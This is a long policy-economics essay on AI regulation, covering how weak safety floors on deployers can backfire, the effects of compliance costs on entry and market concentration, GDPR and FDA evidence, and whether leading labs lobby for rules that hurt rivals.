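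Other rules deal with accuracy and honesty, and most of them apply to firms of any size. US law against deceptive advertising covers developers that exaggerate what their products can do, though the payments may be modest. DoNotPay paid $193,000 over claims about its "robot lawyer". Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking consumer law. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a July 2025 US executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. The only penalty for a developer that falls short is the loss of government sales.

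The EU also requires makers of AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, so that people can recognise AI output. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems on the market before August. The mark shows where the content came from but doesn't show whether it is accurate.

California's law crosses this divide in one provision, which forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The Omnibus addresses a harm that falls between consumer protection and catastrophe. After the Grok scandal, it banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or images of child abuse. The ban applies if the maker intended such output, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards. It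 has no compute or revenue threshold, and violations carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The ban protects people who never chose the product, and any developer that tries to win customers by offering what it forbids risks that fine.

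## Choosing whether to regulate the developer, the deployer or both

A company that sells software for summarizing doctors' notes usually builds it on someone else's foundation model. The model's developer has already decided how to train it and what to test it for. The software company then checks the summaries against real clinical notes, has people review them and monitors errors. Benjamin Laufer, an AI researcher at Cornell Tech, uses this example in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article for Fast Company Middle East. A legislator who wants safer summaries could set a minimum safety standard, or floor, for the developer's model, for the finished product or for both.

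The software company knows most about how doctors will use the finished product, which seems a natural reason to regulate at that stage. However, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak minimum safety standard for the deployer alone can backfire, making the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

### How the two firms divide the work

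*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes how developers and deployers share revenue. The analysis adds regulation to that earlier account and has four steps.

1. The regulator announces its floors.
2. The developer raises the model's safety from zero to a level *x*.
3. The deployer adds *y*, so the finished product has safety x + y.
4. The product earns revenue *r* for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share δ and the deployer keeps the rest.

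Either firm can refuse to take part, and then neither earns anything. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters. Each firm's costs rise with the square of what it adds, so the developer earns δr(x + y) − c₀x² and the deployer earns (1 − δ)r(x + y) − c₁y². Without a rule, they choose

x = δr/(2c₀) and y = (1 − δ)r/(2c₁).

The deployer's contribution to safety does not depend on the developer's, so if the developer did less, the deployer would not make up the difference. The product would be less safe and earn less revenue. The developer keeps working on safety because it would bear part of that loss.

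Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of final safety, the firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. The table shows what they do under different rules.

| Floor on developer | Floor on finished product | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.32 |
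| None | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.19 | 0 |
| 1.1 | None | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | Just under 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

### How a weak floor backfires

A safety floor of 1.6 on the finished product lowers its final safety by a fifth, from 2 to 1.6. The developer can stop its safety work altogether, because the deployer must bring the product up to 1.6 before selling it. The developer then earns 1.6 at no cost, more than the 1.5 it earned before. The deployer does 60% more safety work, which costs it 1.28, but it stays in the market because it still earns 0.32 after that cost.

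The propositions in the paper confirm this result and give the range of floors that backfire. They show that the developer has only two options worth considering. It can keep its unregulated contribution, or cut it to the lowest level at which the deployer will still comply. In the example, that lowest level is zero for any floor up to 2, and the developer earns 1.5 if it keeps its contribution or an amount equal to the floor if it cuts. Floors below 1.5 therefore change nothing, and floors between 1.5 and 2 backfire. Higher floors raise safety up to 8, where neither firm makes a profit, and above 8 both leave the market.

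Laufer and colleagues prove that when both firms receive part of the revenue and costs take this form, some weak safety floor on the deployer backfires. If the deployer would contribute at least as much to safety as the developer without a rule, the risky range extends from the unregulated safety level to half of the developer's contribution below it. In the example, the developer contributes 1, so the range is 0.5 wide.

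The range of safety floors that backfire is wider when the developer receives more of the revenue, because it then does more of the safety work and can save more by stopping that work. Floors between 1.8 and 2 would backfire if the developer's share were 20%, and the range would widen to about 1.2 to 2 if its share were 80%.

Products also need to perform well, and the fuller version of the analysis lets both firms invest in performance as well as safety. Let *a* and *b* be the cost coefficients for performance and safety, *h* the coefficient for how much one raises the cost of the other, and *p* and *s* the revenue from a unit of each. Laufer and colleagues show that some weak floor backfires if, for both firms,

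h < min(√(ab), as/p, bp/s).

When this condition holds, the firms invest in both performance and safety without any rule. If customers pay twice as much for performance as for safety and the two cost coefficients are 1, the condition holds only when *h* is below 0.5. If *h* is 0.6, neither firm would invest in safety without a rule, so no floor could reduce that investment. A floor can therefore backfire where the market already rewards some safety, but not for harms that firms would otherwise ignore, such as many harms to people who are not customers.

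### Why both firms may gain from joint floors

Without a rule, each firm pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half of the resulting revenue. Both would gain if each did a little more, but the developer knows that once it has done its part, the deployer earns most by adding only 1 unit of safety work.

Floors of 1.1 on the developer and 2.2 on the finished product hold both firms to the better arrangement, so final safety rises by a tenth and each firm earns about 1.6. Floors of 2 and 4 maximize their joint profit, and even floors of 3 and 6 leave each firm no worse off than without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that suitable joint floors benefit both firms under a slightly stricter condition that also excludes cases where safety and performance make each other much cheaper.

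This gives firms a legitimate reason to ask for regulation, besides the wish to burden newcomers that Vipra and Korinek suspected. But a developer and a deployer could instead set safety levels in their contract. The argument for a legal minimum is strongest where they would struggle to specify those levels or prove a breach in court.

A floor on the developer can also keep a floor on the finished product from backfiring, and it need not be strict. If the product floor is 1.6, a developer floor of 0.5 is enough, even though it is half of what the developer contributes voluntarily. The developer would earn 1.475 by cutting its contribution to 0.5, less than the 1.5 it earns by continuing as before. A developer floor of 0.3 would be too low, because the developer would earn 1.555 by cutting back. Regulating both firms therefore does not guarantee a safer product, although a floor on the developer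 alone never backfires in this analysis.

### What bargaining changes

The example fixes the revenue split before the regulator announces the floor. If the firms can renegotiate afterward, some of the backfiring disappears. With a floor of 1.6, they maximize their joint profit by reducing the developer's share from 50% to 40%. The developer then gains nothing by stopping its safety work, and final safety stays at 2.

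Floors between about 1.76 and 2 still backfire. The firms could keep the developer working only by cutting its share so far that the deployer would do too much of the work, so they make more together by letting safety fall to the floor. At a floor of 1.8, the developer's share rises to about 89% and it takes all the profit. A deployer would be unlikely to agree to that without some other payment. If the firms instead bargained to make their profits as equal as possible, floors between about 1.71 and 2 would backfire. Laufer and colleagues simulated nearly 50,000 combinations of floors and revenue shares and also found backfiring under three common bargaining rules.

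### Why Tsoy's analysis has no backfiring

In Tsoy's analysis of safety spending by developers and deployers, a minimum safety standard never reduces safety. Laufer and colleagues find that it can, which Tsoy attributes to their assumption of quadratic costs and to their not directly modeling competition and bargaining among the firms.

A deployer's costs determine how it responds to a less safe model. In Tsoy's analysis, each extra unit of a deployer's training costs the same, so the deployer makes up any shortfall below its target even without a rule. A weak floor therefore gives the developer no new opportunity to pass work on to the deployer. Competition among deployers changes the target, but they still make up the shortfall. The deployer in the example above instead adds 1 whatever it receives, and adds more only if the floor requires it.

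The way the developer is paid can also keep a rule from backfiring, even with quadratic costs. Suppose the developer receives half of what remains after the deployer has paid for its own safety work, which is close to the bargain in Tsoy's analysis. Without a rule, the developer adds 1 to safety, the deployer adds 2 and the developer earns 1.5. If the developer stopped its safety work under a floor of 2.5, the deployer's costs would rise from 2 to about 3.1 and the developer's fee would shrink, leaving the developer with about 0.94. The developer therefore continues its safety work.

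Many developers charge published prices per token. A deployer that has to spend more on safety gets no discount, so these fees resemble a share of revenue more than a share of profit. A large deployer, such as a big bank, may be able to negotiate a lower fee if it has to do more of the safety work. A minimum safety requirement for deployers is therefore probably more likely to backfire where they are small and pay list prices.

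### Floors in one industry

The same foundation model may support products for hospitals, law firms and banks. In one illustration by Laufer and colleagues, imposing the same minimum safety standard on deployers in three such industries makes the products less safe in all three.

A safety floor in only one industry can reduce safety in another. Suppose a developer serves one medical deployer and one banking deployer, with the same costs and revenue shares as before. Without a floor, the developer adds 2 because it gains from both products, and each deployer adds 1, so both products reach 3. If the regulator then sets a floor of 3.2 for medical products only, the developer cuts its contribution to 1 because the medical deployer will make up the difference. The developer's earnings rise from 4 to 4.7. The medical product reaches 3.2, but the banking product falls to 2.

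A medical regulator would consider this rule a success because the regulator would have no reason to examine banking products. The risk is greatest when a regulated industry makes up a large share of a developer's sales. A minimum safety standard for the developer's model would protect both industries, but it could not cover risks that arise only in a hospital or a bank.

### Telling a weak floor from a strong one

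In this analysis, a floor is weak if it is no higher than the safety level the product would reach without it. A regulator therefore has to estimate that level, and an underestimate can lead it to set a floor that reduces safety. If the true level is 2 but the regulator believes it is 1.5, a floor 10% above the estimate would be 1.65. The regulator would expect an improvement, but safety would fall from 2 to 1.65.

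Products also differ in safety, so the same floor can be strong for a careless deployer and weak for a careful one. The regulator therefore needs to know the spread of safety levels across the industry, not just the average, and to estimate how much of each product's safety comes from the developer. It could test the developer's model and the finished product on the same tasks, then ask deployers what they changed.

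Deployers that have switched foundation models could provide further evidence. If they did more safety work after moving to a less safe model, they behave more like the deployers in Tsoy's analysis, and a weak floor is less likely to do harm. If their safety work stayed the same and their products became less safe, a weak floor is more likely to backfire.

A strong floor can become weak as safety work gets cheaper. If both firms' costs fell by 20%, the unregulated product's safety level in the example would be 2.5 instead of 2. A floor of 2.2 on the deployer alone would then hold safety below what the market would have provided. Inspectors would find nothing wrong, because every product would still comply. The regulator could reduce this risk by reviewing the floor regularly, or by adding a floor on the developer close to what the best developers already do.

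### Which firm can do the work

The calculations treat a unit of the developer's safety work as equal to a unit of the deployer's, but the two firms often do different kinds of safety work. Fast Company Middle East's article notes that a medical software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the foundation model, while the developer cannot anticipate every clinical use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* finds a similar gap among users, who understand their own purposes best but may not know about failures that other firms have already identified.

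If a deployer cannot replace the developer's work, a product may pass its required tests while becoming less safe in other ways. For example, the notes software could meet a minimum standard that covers only the accuracy of its summaries, yet reveal patient records to anyone who phrases a request cleverly.

Deployers can also weaken the safety a developer has built into a model, as Seth and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments showed. Laufer and colleagues assume that a deployer can only add safety, so they probably overstate what a minimum safety standard for the developer alone can achieve.

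*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers three responses to harmful modifications of AI models. Governments could regulate deployers directly, require developers to reduce the risks of later modification, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. The paper argues that duties on developers will probably be necessary. It recommends more caution about regulating deployers because they are numerous and varied, but says this may be justified where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

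Duties on developers are easier to apply when deployers fine-tune a model on the developer's computers, the arrangement that Qian and colleagues describe, because the developer could test each modified version before making it available. The developer cannot test the changes that deployers make to open-weight models on their own machines, so a rule that covers those changes has to bind the deployer.

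The EU's delayed high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. For errors in a hiring tool, they may work much like a minimum safety standard for the deployer alone, because developers' existing safety duties focus on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.

### Signs that developers are passing work on

Developers' contracts already place much of the risk of wrong answers on their customers. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that the major suppliers of AI to businesses do not guarantee accurate output and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. Under such a cap, a deployer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most 4% of its loss from the developer. Suppliers also exclude consequential losses, which could reduce that amount further.

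The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, found that all the terms it examined made users solely responsible for ensuring that output met the provider's requirements, and liable for complaints from third parties. None explained how users could control the output of a model they could reach only through the provider's service. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* adds that customers must accept such terms as written or go without the product. However, in a larger study, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) found some terms that were surprisingly favourable to users.

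These contracts determine who pays after a failure. They are weak evidence about safety work, because a developer can refuse liability and still test its model thoroughly to keep its customers. They also don't show backfiring, which would require developers to do less safety work because of a rule on deployers. The evidence for backfiring is still theoretical. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, the later journal version, cautions that its numbers are illustrations and do not measure the effects of any current law.

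A regulator could look for the effect by testing foundation models before and after a rule on deployers comes into force. The clearest warning would be new foundation models doing worse on the regulated tests while deployers spend more on safety and their finished products only just meet the floor. Products clustering at the floor are not enough evidence on their own, because a strong floor that works has the same result.

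Changes in developers' documents could provide earlier warning. A developer might stop publishing results for a test that deployers now have to run, or start charging for a safety filter that used to be standard. Either change could have an innocent explanation, such as a better test or a filter that only some customers need, so the regulator should ask what replaced the old work and whether the deployer has the access and skill to do it. The regulator should also compare developers that sell mainly to the regulated industry with those that sell mainly elsewhere, since a decline in safety work across both groups may have nothing to do with the rule.

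## Estimating what compliance costs do to entry and market shares

Any safety duty on developers or deployers costs money to meet, and part of that cost is usually the same whatever the firm's size. A fixed cost of $10 million a year is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion and 10% for one that takes in $100 million.

These percentages show which developers bear the heavier burden, but not whether any will leave the market. That depends on how close the weakest developer already is to making a loss. Suppose five equal developers each earn $100 million a year before fixed costs of $95 million. A new duty that costs each of them $10 million a year would make all five unprofitable, so one leaves. In the usual model of quantity competition, each of the other four then earns $144 million before fixed costs. Their market shares rise from 20% to 25%, and the concentration index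 rises from 2,000 to 2,500. If fixed costs had been $85 million, all five would have stayed and their shares would not have changed.

Entrants also often pay for compliance before they know whether their model will sell. For example, a start-up with a one-in-ten chance of earning $200 million and costs of $15 million expects to gain $5 million, so it enters. If it must also spend $10 million on compliance before launch, it expects to lose $5 million and stays out. If the duty applied only once the model had succeeded, the expected compliance cost would be $1 million and the start-up would still enter, but nobody would check the model when it first reached customers.

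Some safety costs grow with use, so they don't favour large developers in this way. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 takes about 20% as much computation as the use it covers, so a developer with a tenth of the customers would need about a tenth of the monitoring. An estimate of a rule's effect on entry should therefore separate the costs that grow with use from those that don't.

### What a threshold changes

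A revenue threshold can reverse the advantage of size. If the $10 million duty applies only above $500 million in revenue, the developer with $100 million pays nothing and the largest pays 0.02% of its revenue. A firm just above the threshold bears the heaviest burden, at 2%.

A developer with revenue just below a $500 million regulatory threshold may prefer not to cross it. If crossing adds $10 million in compliance costs and each extra dollar of revenue brings 20 cents of profit, the developer needs another $50 million in sales to recover those costs, so it would rather report $499 million than anything between $500 million and about $550 million. Economists call the resulting cluster of firms just below a threshold "bunching".

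Bunching just below the American revenue threshold is probably a small problem. A developer whose revenue doubles every year passes through that range in less than two months, and few would give up such growth to save $10 million. Splitting the company would not keep it under the threshold, because affiliates' revenue counts too (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Compute thresholds are easier to avoid. A developer that planned to use 10% more computation than the limit can shorten the training run, and the model will usually be only slightly worse.

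Legislators can reduce bunching by adding duties in steps. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending some of the EU AI Act's relief for small firms, on technical documentation and quality management, to companies with up to 750 staff and €150 million in turnover (Wired-Gov, *EU simplification agenda*). A growing company would then lose its relief in stages.

An exemption is safe only as long as small firms' models are less dangerous. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, according to Latham & Watkins. Yearly review may be too slow for this market, since DeepSeek-V3 came close to the performance of much more expensive models while staying below both compute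 thresholds.

### How a quality floor can sharpen competition

Besides adding fixed costs, a minimum quality standard makes products more alike, which changes how hard firms compete. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied firms that first spend money on quality and then compete on price. Without a standard, one firm sells a basic product and the other a premium one, and both keep their products far apart in quality to avoid a price war. A standard forces the basic product closer to the premium one. The premium firm responds by improving its own product, but it cannot fully restore the gap, so prices fall relative to quality.

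The table shows the results of a simple version of this model, in which the value buyers place on quality is spread evenly across them and the cost of quality rises with its square. Each figure is indexed to 100 for the case without a floor, and welfare is the buyers' gain plus both firms' profits.

| | Floor 66% above the basic product's old quality | Floor just over twice that quality |
|---|---|---|
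| Basic product's quality | 166 | Withdrawn |
| Basic product's price | 146 | Withdrawn |
| Premium product's quality | 102 | 99 |
| Premium product's price | 90 | 116 |
| Basic firm's profit | 56 | 0 |
| Premium firm's profit | 78 | 128 |
| Buyers' gain | 122 | 72 |
| Welfare | 105 | 90 |

With the lower floor, buyers gain 22% and both firms lose profit. With the higher floor, the basic firm cannot cover its costs and leaves the market, so the premium firm becomes a monopolist and buyers end up worse off than with no rule. A regulator who asks only whether a floor raises quality could therefore miss that competition collapses if the floor is set just above the best level.

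Ronnen adds that the case for a quality floor is stronger when quality benefits people other than the buyer, as it does with safety products. *A dynamic perspective on minimum quality standards under Cournot competition* (2011) explains why a floor can help even without such benefits. An unregulated firm sets quality to suit the customer who is only just willing to buy, and that customer cares less about quality than the average one. A floor corrects this, and it also corrects firms' tendency to make their products too different from one another in order to avoid competition.

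The result depends on firms competing on price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, let them compete on quantity instead and found that a mild floor always lowers total welfare. If the firms in the example above compete on quantity, and a floor raises the basic product's quality by 11%, buyers gain about 2.5%, but the firms lose more than buyers gain, so total welfare falls by about 0.6%. A consumer authority might still want this floor, since the authority can give less weight to the firms' profits.

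The effect of a minimum quality standard also depends on the number of firms. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, found that a standard raises average quality when three firms compete on quantity, the opposite of the result when three firms compete on price.

Foundation model markets have features of both price and quantity competition. Developers publish prices and cut them often, but OpenAI limited quantity when it ran so short of computing power that it turned away subscribers to its $200 plan. A regulator should expect Ronnen's result where developers have spare capacity, and be less confident of it during a chip shortage. The theory also assumes that buyers can see quality, so it applies better to reliability than to hidden faults.

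### When the leader faces a stricter safety limit than the entrant

A minimum safety standard applies to every developer, but established developers may face more pressure to be safe than newcomers. Regulators watch established developers more closely, and with so many people using their models, someone soon finds each fault. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) calculated how much this difference helps an entrant in *Safety vs. Performance*.

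In one theoretical model of market entry, an incumbent and an entrant each decide what share of their training examples to label with the most useful answer and what share to label with the safest one. Each company then fits a statistical model to its examples. Because the two kinds of answer differ, making the model safer makes it less useful. Each company must keep its safety violations below a limit to avoid damage to its reputation, and the incumbent's limit is stricter. Customers choose the model that performs best.

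Let *L* measure how far apart the most useful and the safest answers are. If an incumbent with unlimited data labels a share α of it for usefulness, its safety violation is α²L and its performance error is (1 − α)²L. A limit of τ on violations therefore leaves it with an error of

(√L − √τ)²,

and more data cannot reduce this. An entrant with no safety limit can label all its data for usefulness. With *N* examples, its error is roughly N^(−ν), where ν measures how fast errors shrink as data grows. It catches up with the incumbent when

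N = (√L − √τ)^(−2/ν),

apart from a constant factor. This number is finite, so a newcomer can overtake a company with infinite data.

Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from measurements of language models. With L set at 1, an incumbent whose safety limit requires it to label 20% of its data for safety has an error of 0.04. If a looser limit lets it label only 10%, its error falls to 0.01, and the entrant needs about 59 times as much data to match it as it needed to match an error of 0.04. Loosening the incumbent's safety limit can therefore raise the barrier to entry considerably.

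When the incumbent's data is also limited, the entrant's advantage depends on how much data the incumbent has. If the incumbent has little, both companies are limited mainly by a lack of examples, and the entrant needs about as many as the incumbent. In a fairly narrow middle range, doubling the incumbent's data increases the amount the entrant needs by only 68%. Beyond that range, adding to the incumbent's data doesn't increase the amount the entrant needs.

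The advantage shrinks quickly if the entrant also has a safety limit. Let *D* be the gap between the errors the two companies would have with unlimited data. Halving *D* multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8 when *D* is large and by 15 or more when it is small. If the limits are equal, *D* is zero and no finite amount of data lets the entrant match an incumbent with unlimited data.

In this model, easy entry trades off against equal safety. An entrant succeeds because it is less safe, so each customer it wins moves to a more dangerous foundation model. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom. A threshold that exempts small developers may have the same effect if the exempt firms do less safety work. The state laws don't require a particular level of safety, so the difference between large and small developers comes more from publicity than from law.

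The trade-off is weaker where safety work also makes the product more useful. Customers who want correct tax advice, for example, benefit from reliability work, so a developer that skips it loses customers. The trade-off is strongest where safeguards protect outsiders but don't benefit the customer. The model also doesn't cover what happens after entry. A newcomer that grows will attract the same scrutiny as the incumbent, and may then fall behind again because it has less data.

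A government that wants both easy entry and equal safety can keep one safety limit for everyone and make it cheaper to meet, for example by offering free testing. Free testing removes a fixed cost but not incumbents' advantage in data, so entrants may also need public data sets or computing power.

### Published estimates of compliance costs

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act range from negligible to about a sixth of a product's cost, mainly because they measure different things. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and a 2024 estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system.

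Much of the early dispute concerned quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to check and document its work. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included the cost of setting one up, which can reach hundreds of thousands of euros. European Commission staff left it out because they believed most companies making AI systems already had one. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports Mueller's view that the average burden depends on what fraction of AI systems the law treats as high-risk. A 17% cost would average 1.7% of all AI spending if it applied to a tenth of that spending, and 6.8% if it applied to two fifths. Commission staff were probably right about large medical companies but wrong about many start-ups, which are the firms that matter for entry.

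The most detailed estimate for foundation models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It used the European Parliament's draft, which was harsher on developers than other versions then under negotiation. It assumed that testing a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would require five extra staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluation would add about €101,000, and documentation and quality management €360,000.

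| Training compute | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in computation raises the compliance cost by only about 70%, so the cost as a share of investment is 19 times higher for the smallest developer in the table than for the largest. The Future Society nevertheless calls the cost negligible for developers of every size, and a cost of 1.34% of investment would rarely keep a firm from entering.

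The percentages look small partly because the investment includes buying the chips outright. By the earlier estimate, renting enough computing power for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and the same compliance cost is roughly 7 or 8% of that. Rent is too small a base, since it leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but €234 million is too large a base for a firm that rents. The compliance estimate also leaves out the cost of delay. If a model would earn $1 million a day, a two-week delay for testing costs far more than the testing staff.

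The savings the European Commission has published for its simplification plans give a rough idea of the costs it is removing. Eunews (2025) reports savings of at least €225 million a year from extending the AI Act's small-firm relief to slightly larger companies. The better-known figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, from the Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), covers the whole package of digital reforms, so it is not a suitable estimate of what AI rules cost.

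Estimates for the American laws are weaker. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* suggests that AI legislation could cost billions of dollars across the economy, but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". As an alternative, it had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed under a California privacy rule and a federal reporting rule. Neither rule is one of the state frontier laws, and the models had no payroll records to work from. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists the law's costs to the state and its agencies, which are little guide to developers' costs.

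The $500 million revenue threshold limits compliance costs as a share of a developer's revenue. Even if the main duties cost $10 million a year, a covered developer would spend at most 2% of its revenue on them. The cost would have to reach $50 million a year to take 10% of the smallest covered developer's revenue. Compliance costs under the current state laws are therefore unlikely to keep many developers out of the market.

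### What European privacy law did to web suppliers and apps

The measured effects of older rules can show what estimates miss. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires firms to limit and protect the personal data they process. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examined the GDPR's effect on the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018, the researchers used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites and record each site's suppliers, through a connection that made the visits appear to come from France.

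One week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers. They mostly kept the large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained the most. In advertising, the category regulators criticised most, websites cut suppliers by 24% and concentration rose by 25%. The overall drop in suppliers and rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of the year, but advertising was still 6% more concentrated.

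The suppliers' own compliance costs don't fully explain this. Websites shared the legal risk, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large suppliers because these had better products or seemed more likely to comply. A hospital choosing a foundation model under a strict liability rule might favour a well-known developer for the same reason, even if the rule cost small developers nothing. A trusted certificate could help small developers in that situation.

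The rebound is harder to interpret than the drop. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have started using more suppliers again once they saw little risk of a fine. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, and there was no clearly unaffected group of websites for comparison. The sudden drop in May 2018 is solid evidence of a short-term effect, but the rebound doesn't show that the effects of a well-enforced rule would be only temporary.

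*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and entry of new apps fell by 47%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built.

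Most apps have few users, but developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so these losses include some that would have. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* puts the fall in successful new apps at more than 40%, almost as large as the fall in all new apps. Janßen and colleagues use a model of demand and entry to estimate that consumers would lose 32% of their gain from apps in the long run. This estimate excludes any privacy benefits that users don't notice.

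These numbers are less certain than they look. The law applied to anyone with European users, so Janßen and colleagues had no apps outside the law to compare with. Entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is unlikely to have caused the fall in Google's store. The comparison with Apple does not cover the disappearance of old apps, some of which Google may have removed for its own reasons.

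The app results apply more to AI deployers than to developers. Thousands of small firms build products on foundation models, often cheaply and without knowing which will succeed. Few firms could afford to train a frontier model even without regulation. A documentation requirement that hardly affects how many developers enter could therefore prevent many deployers from launching.

### When lighter approval did not mean less safety

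American medical devices provide evidence on the effects of loosening rules. The US Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes. High-risk devices in Class III need approval based on clinical evidence, which costs a firm about $75 million on average. Most Class II devices need a simpler clearance, which costs about $24 million and causes a ten-month delay. Most Class I devices need only registration. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 firms, most of them young.

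*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) studies what happened when the agency moved a type of device to a lower class. It compares each affected type with similar types that stayed in their class, before and after the change. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more plausible that the change caused the later differences.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
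|---|---|---|
| Entry by new firms | Up about 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No clear change, possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

Small and inexperienced firms responded most. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, the firms with the least experience with the agency submitted about 850% more devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more. Part of the barrier was therefore not knowing how to deal with the regulator, which a fee waiver would not fix.

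Rogers attributes the surprising fall in hospitalisations mainly to liability. Firms with Class II clearance could often cite it as a defence in court. Once their devices moved to Class I, they lost that defence, so injuries became more expensive for them. Safety improved most at large firms, which cannot escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. When the agency deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after the defence was no longer available, safety did not change.

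The results for Class III are less reassuring. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which addresses an earlier version of the study, the health economist Fiedler described the evidence on patient harm after moves out of Class III as mixed and somewhat noisy. Rogers also finds that lighter approval is safer for older technologies. Moves out of Class III are estimated to increase serious harm for technologies that have been on the market for less than about 30 years and to reduce it for older ones. For moves out of Class II, the threshold is about 63 years.

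Foundation models are much younger than that, and developers replace them every few months, so nobody has decades of experience with their failures. The study therefore supports lighter approval for familiar uses, such as transcription, more than for frontier models. It also gives a reason not to let approval shield a developer from lawsuits. If an AI law treats a passed test as a defence, developers could become less careful about everything the test leaves out. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, but some large insurers now exclude AI from their general policies.

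### Whether leading labs want rules that hurt their rivals

Compliance costs can drive out rivals, so an established lab that asks for regulation invites suspicion. Revell (2026) reports in *Top AI companies call for safety measures* that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were raising alarms about safety while critics warned that regulation could stifle innovation. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) connects the big American labs' warnings with the cheaper Chinese open-weight models that are eroding their commercial lead.

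The suspicion makes economic sense when a rule would drive rivals out of the market. In the quality-floor example, a floor that the weaker firm could meet cut the leader's profit by 22%, while a floor that drove the weaker firm out raised it by 28%. A lab that cared only about profit would therefore oppose mild rules and support severe ones, as long as it could meet the severe ones more easily than its rivals could.

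Defenders of the labs can point out that the main duties in the state laws apply to the labs, not to small firms. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, since Google and OpenAI were already asking for regulation in 2023, well before the recent surge of Chinese open-weight models. And a rule that benefits a lab can still be right, because the danger of a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't depend on who profits from restricting it.

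Industry influence may produce weak safety rules as easily as strict ones, judging by who supported California's two frontier AI bills. The first, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits and set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, or $14 million for a $140 million training run. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that its successor, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. An earlier draft also required yearly outside audits, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. Removing these duties helped the largest developers.

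Microsoft, OpenAI and the much smaller French developer Mistral accepted the EU's voluntary code, while Meta refused, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. If the code mainly protected large firms, one would expect Mistral to have refused and Meta to have signed. Signing also added less burden than it might seem, because the law applies either way and EU officials promised signatories simpler compliance. These facts don't show what each company said to officials in private.

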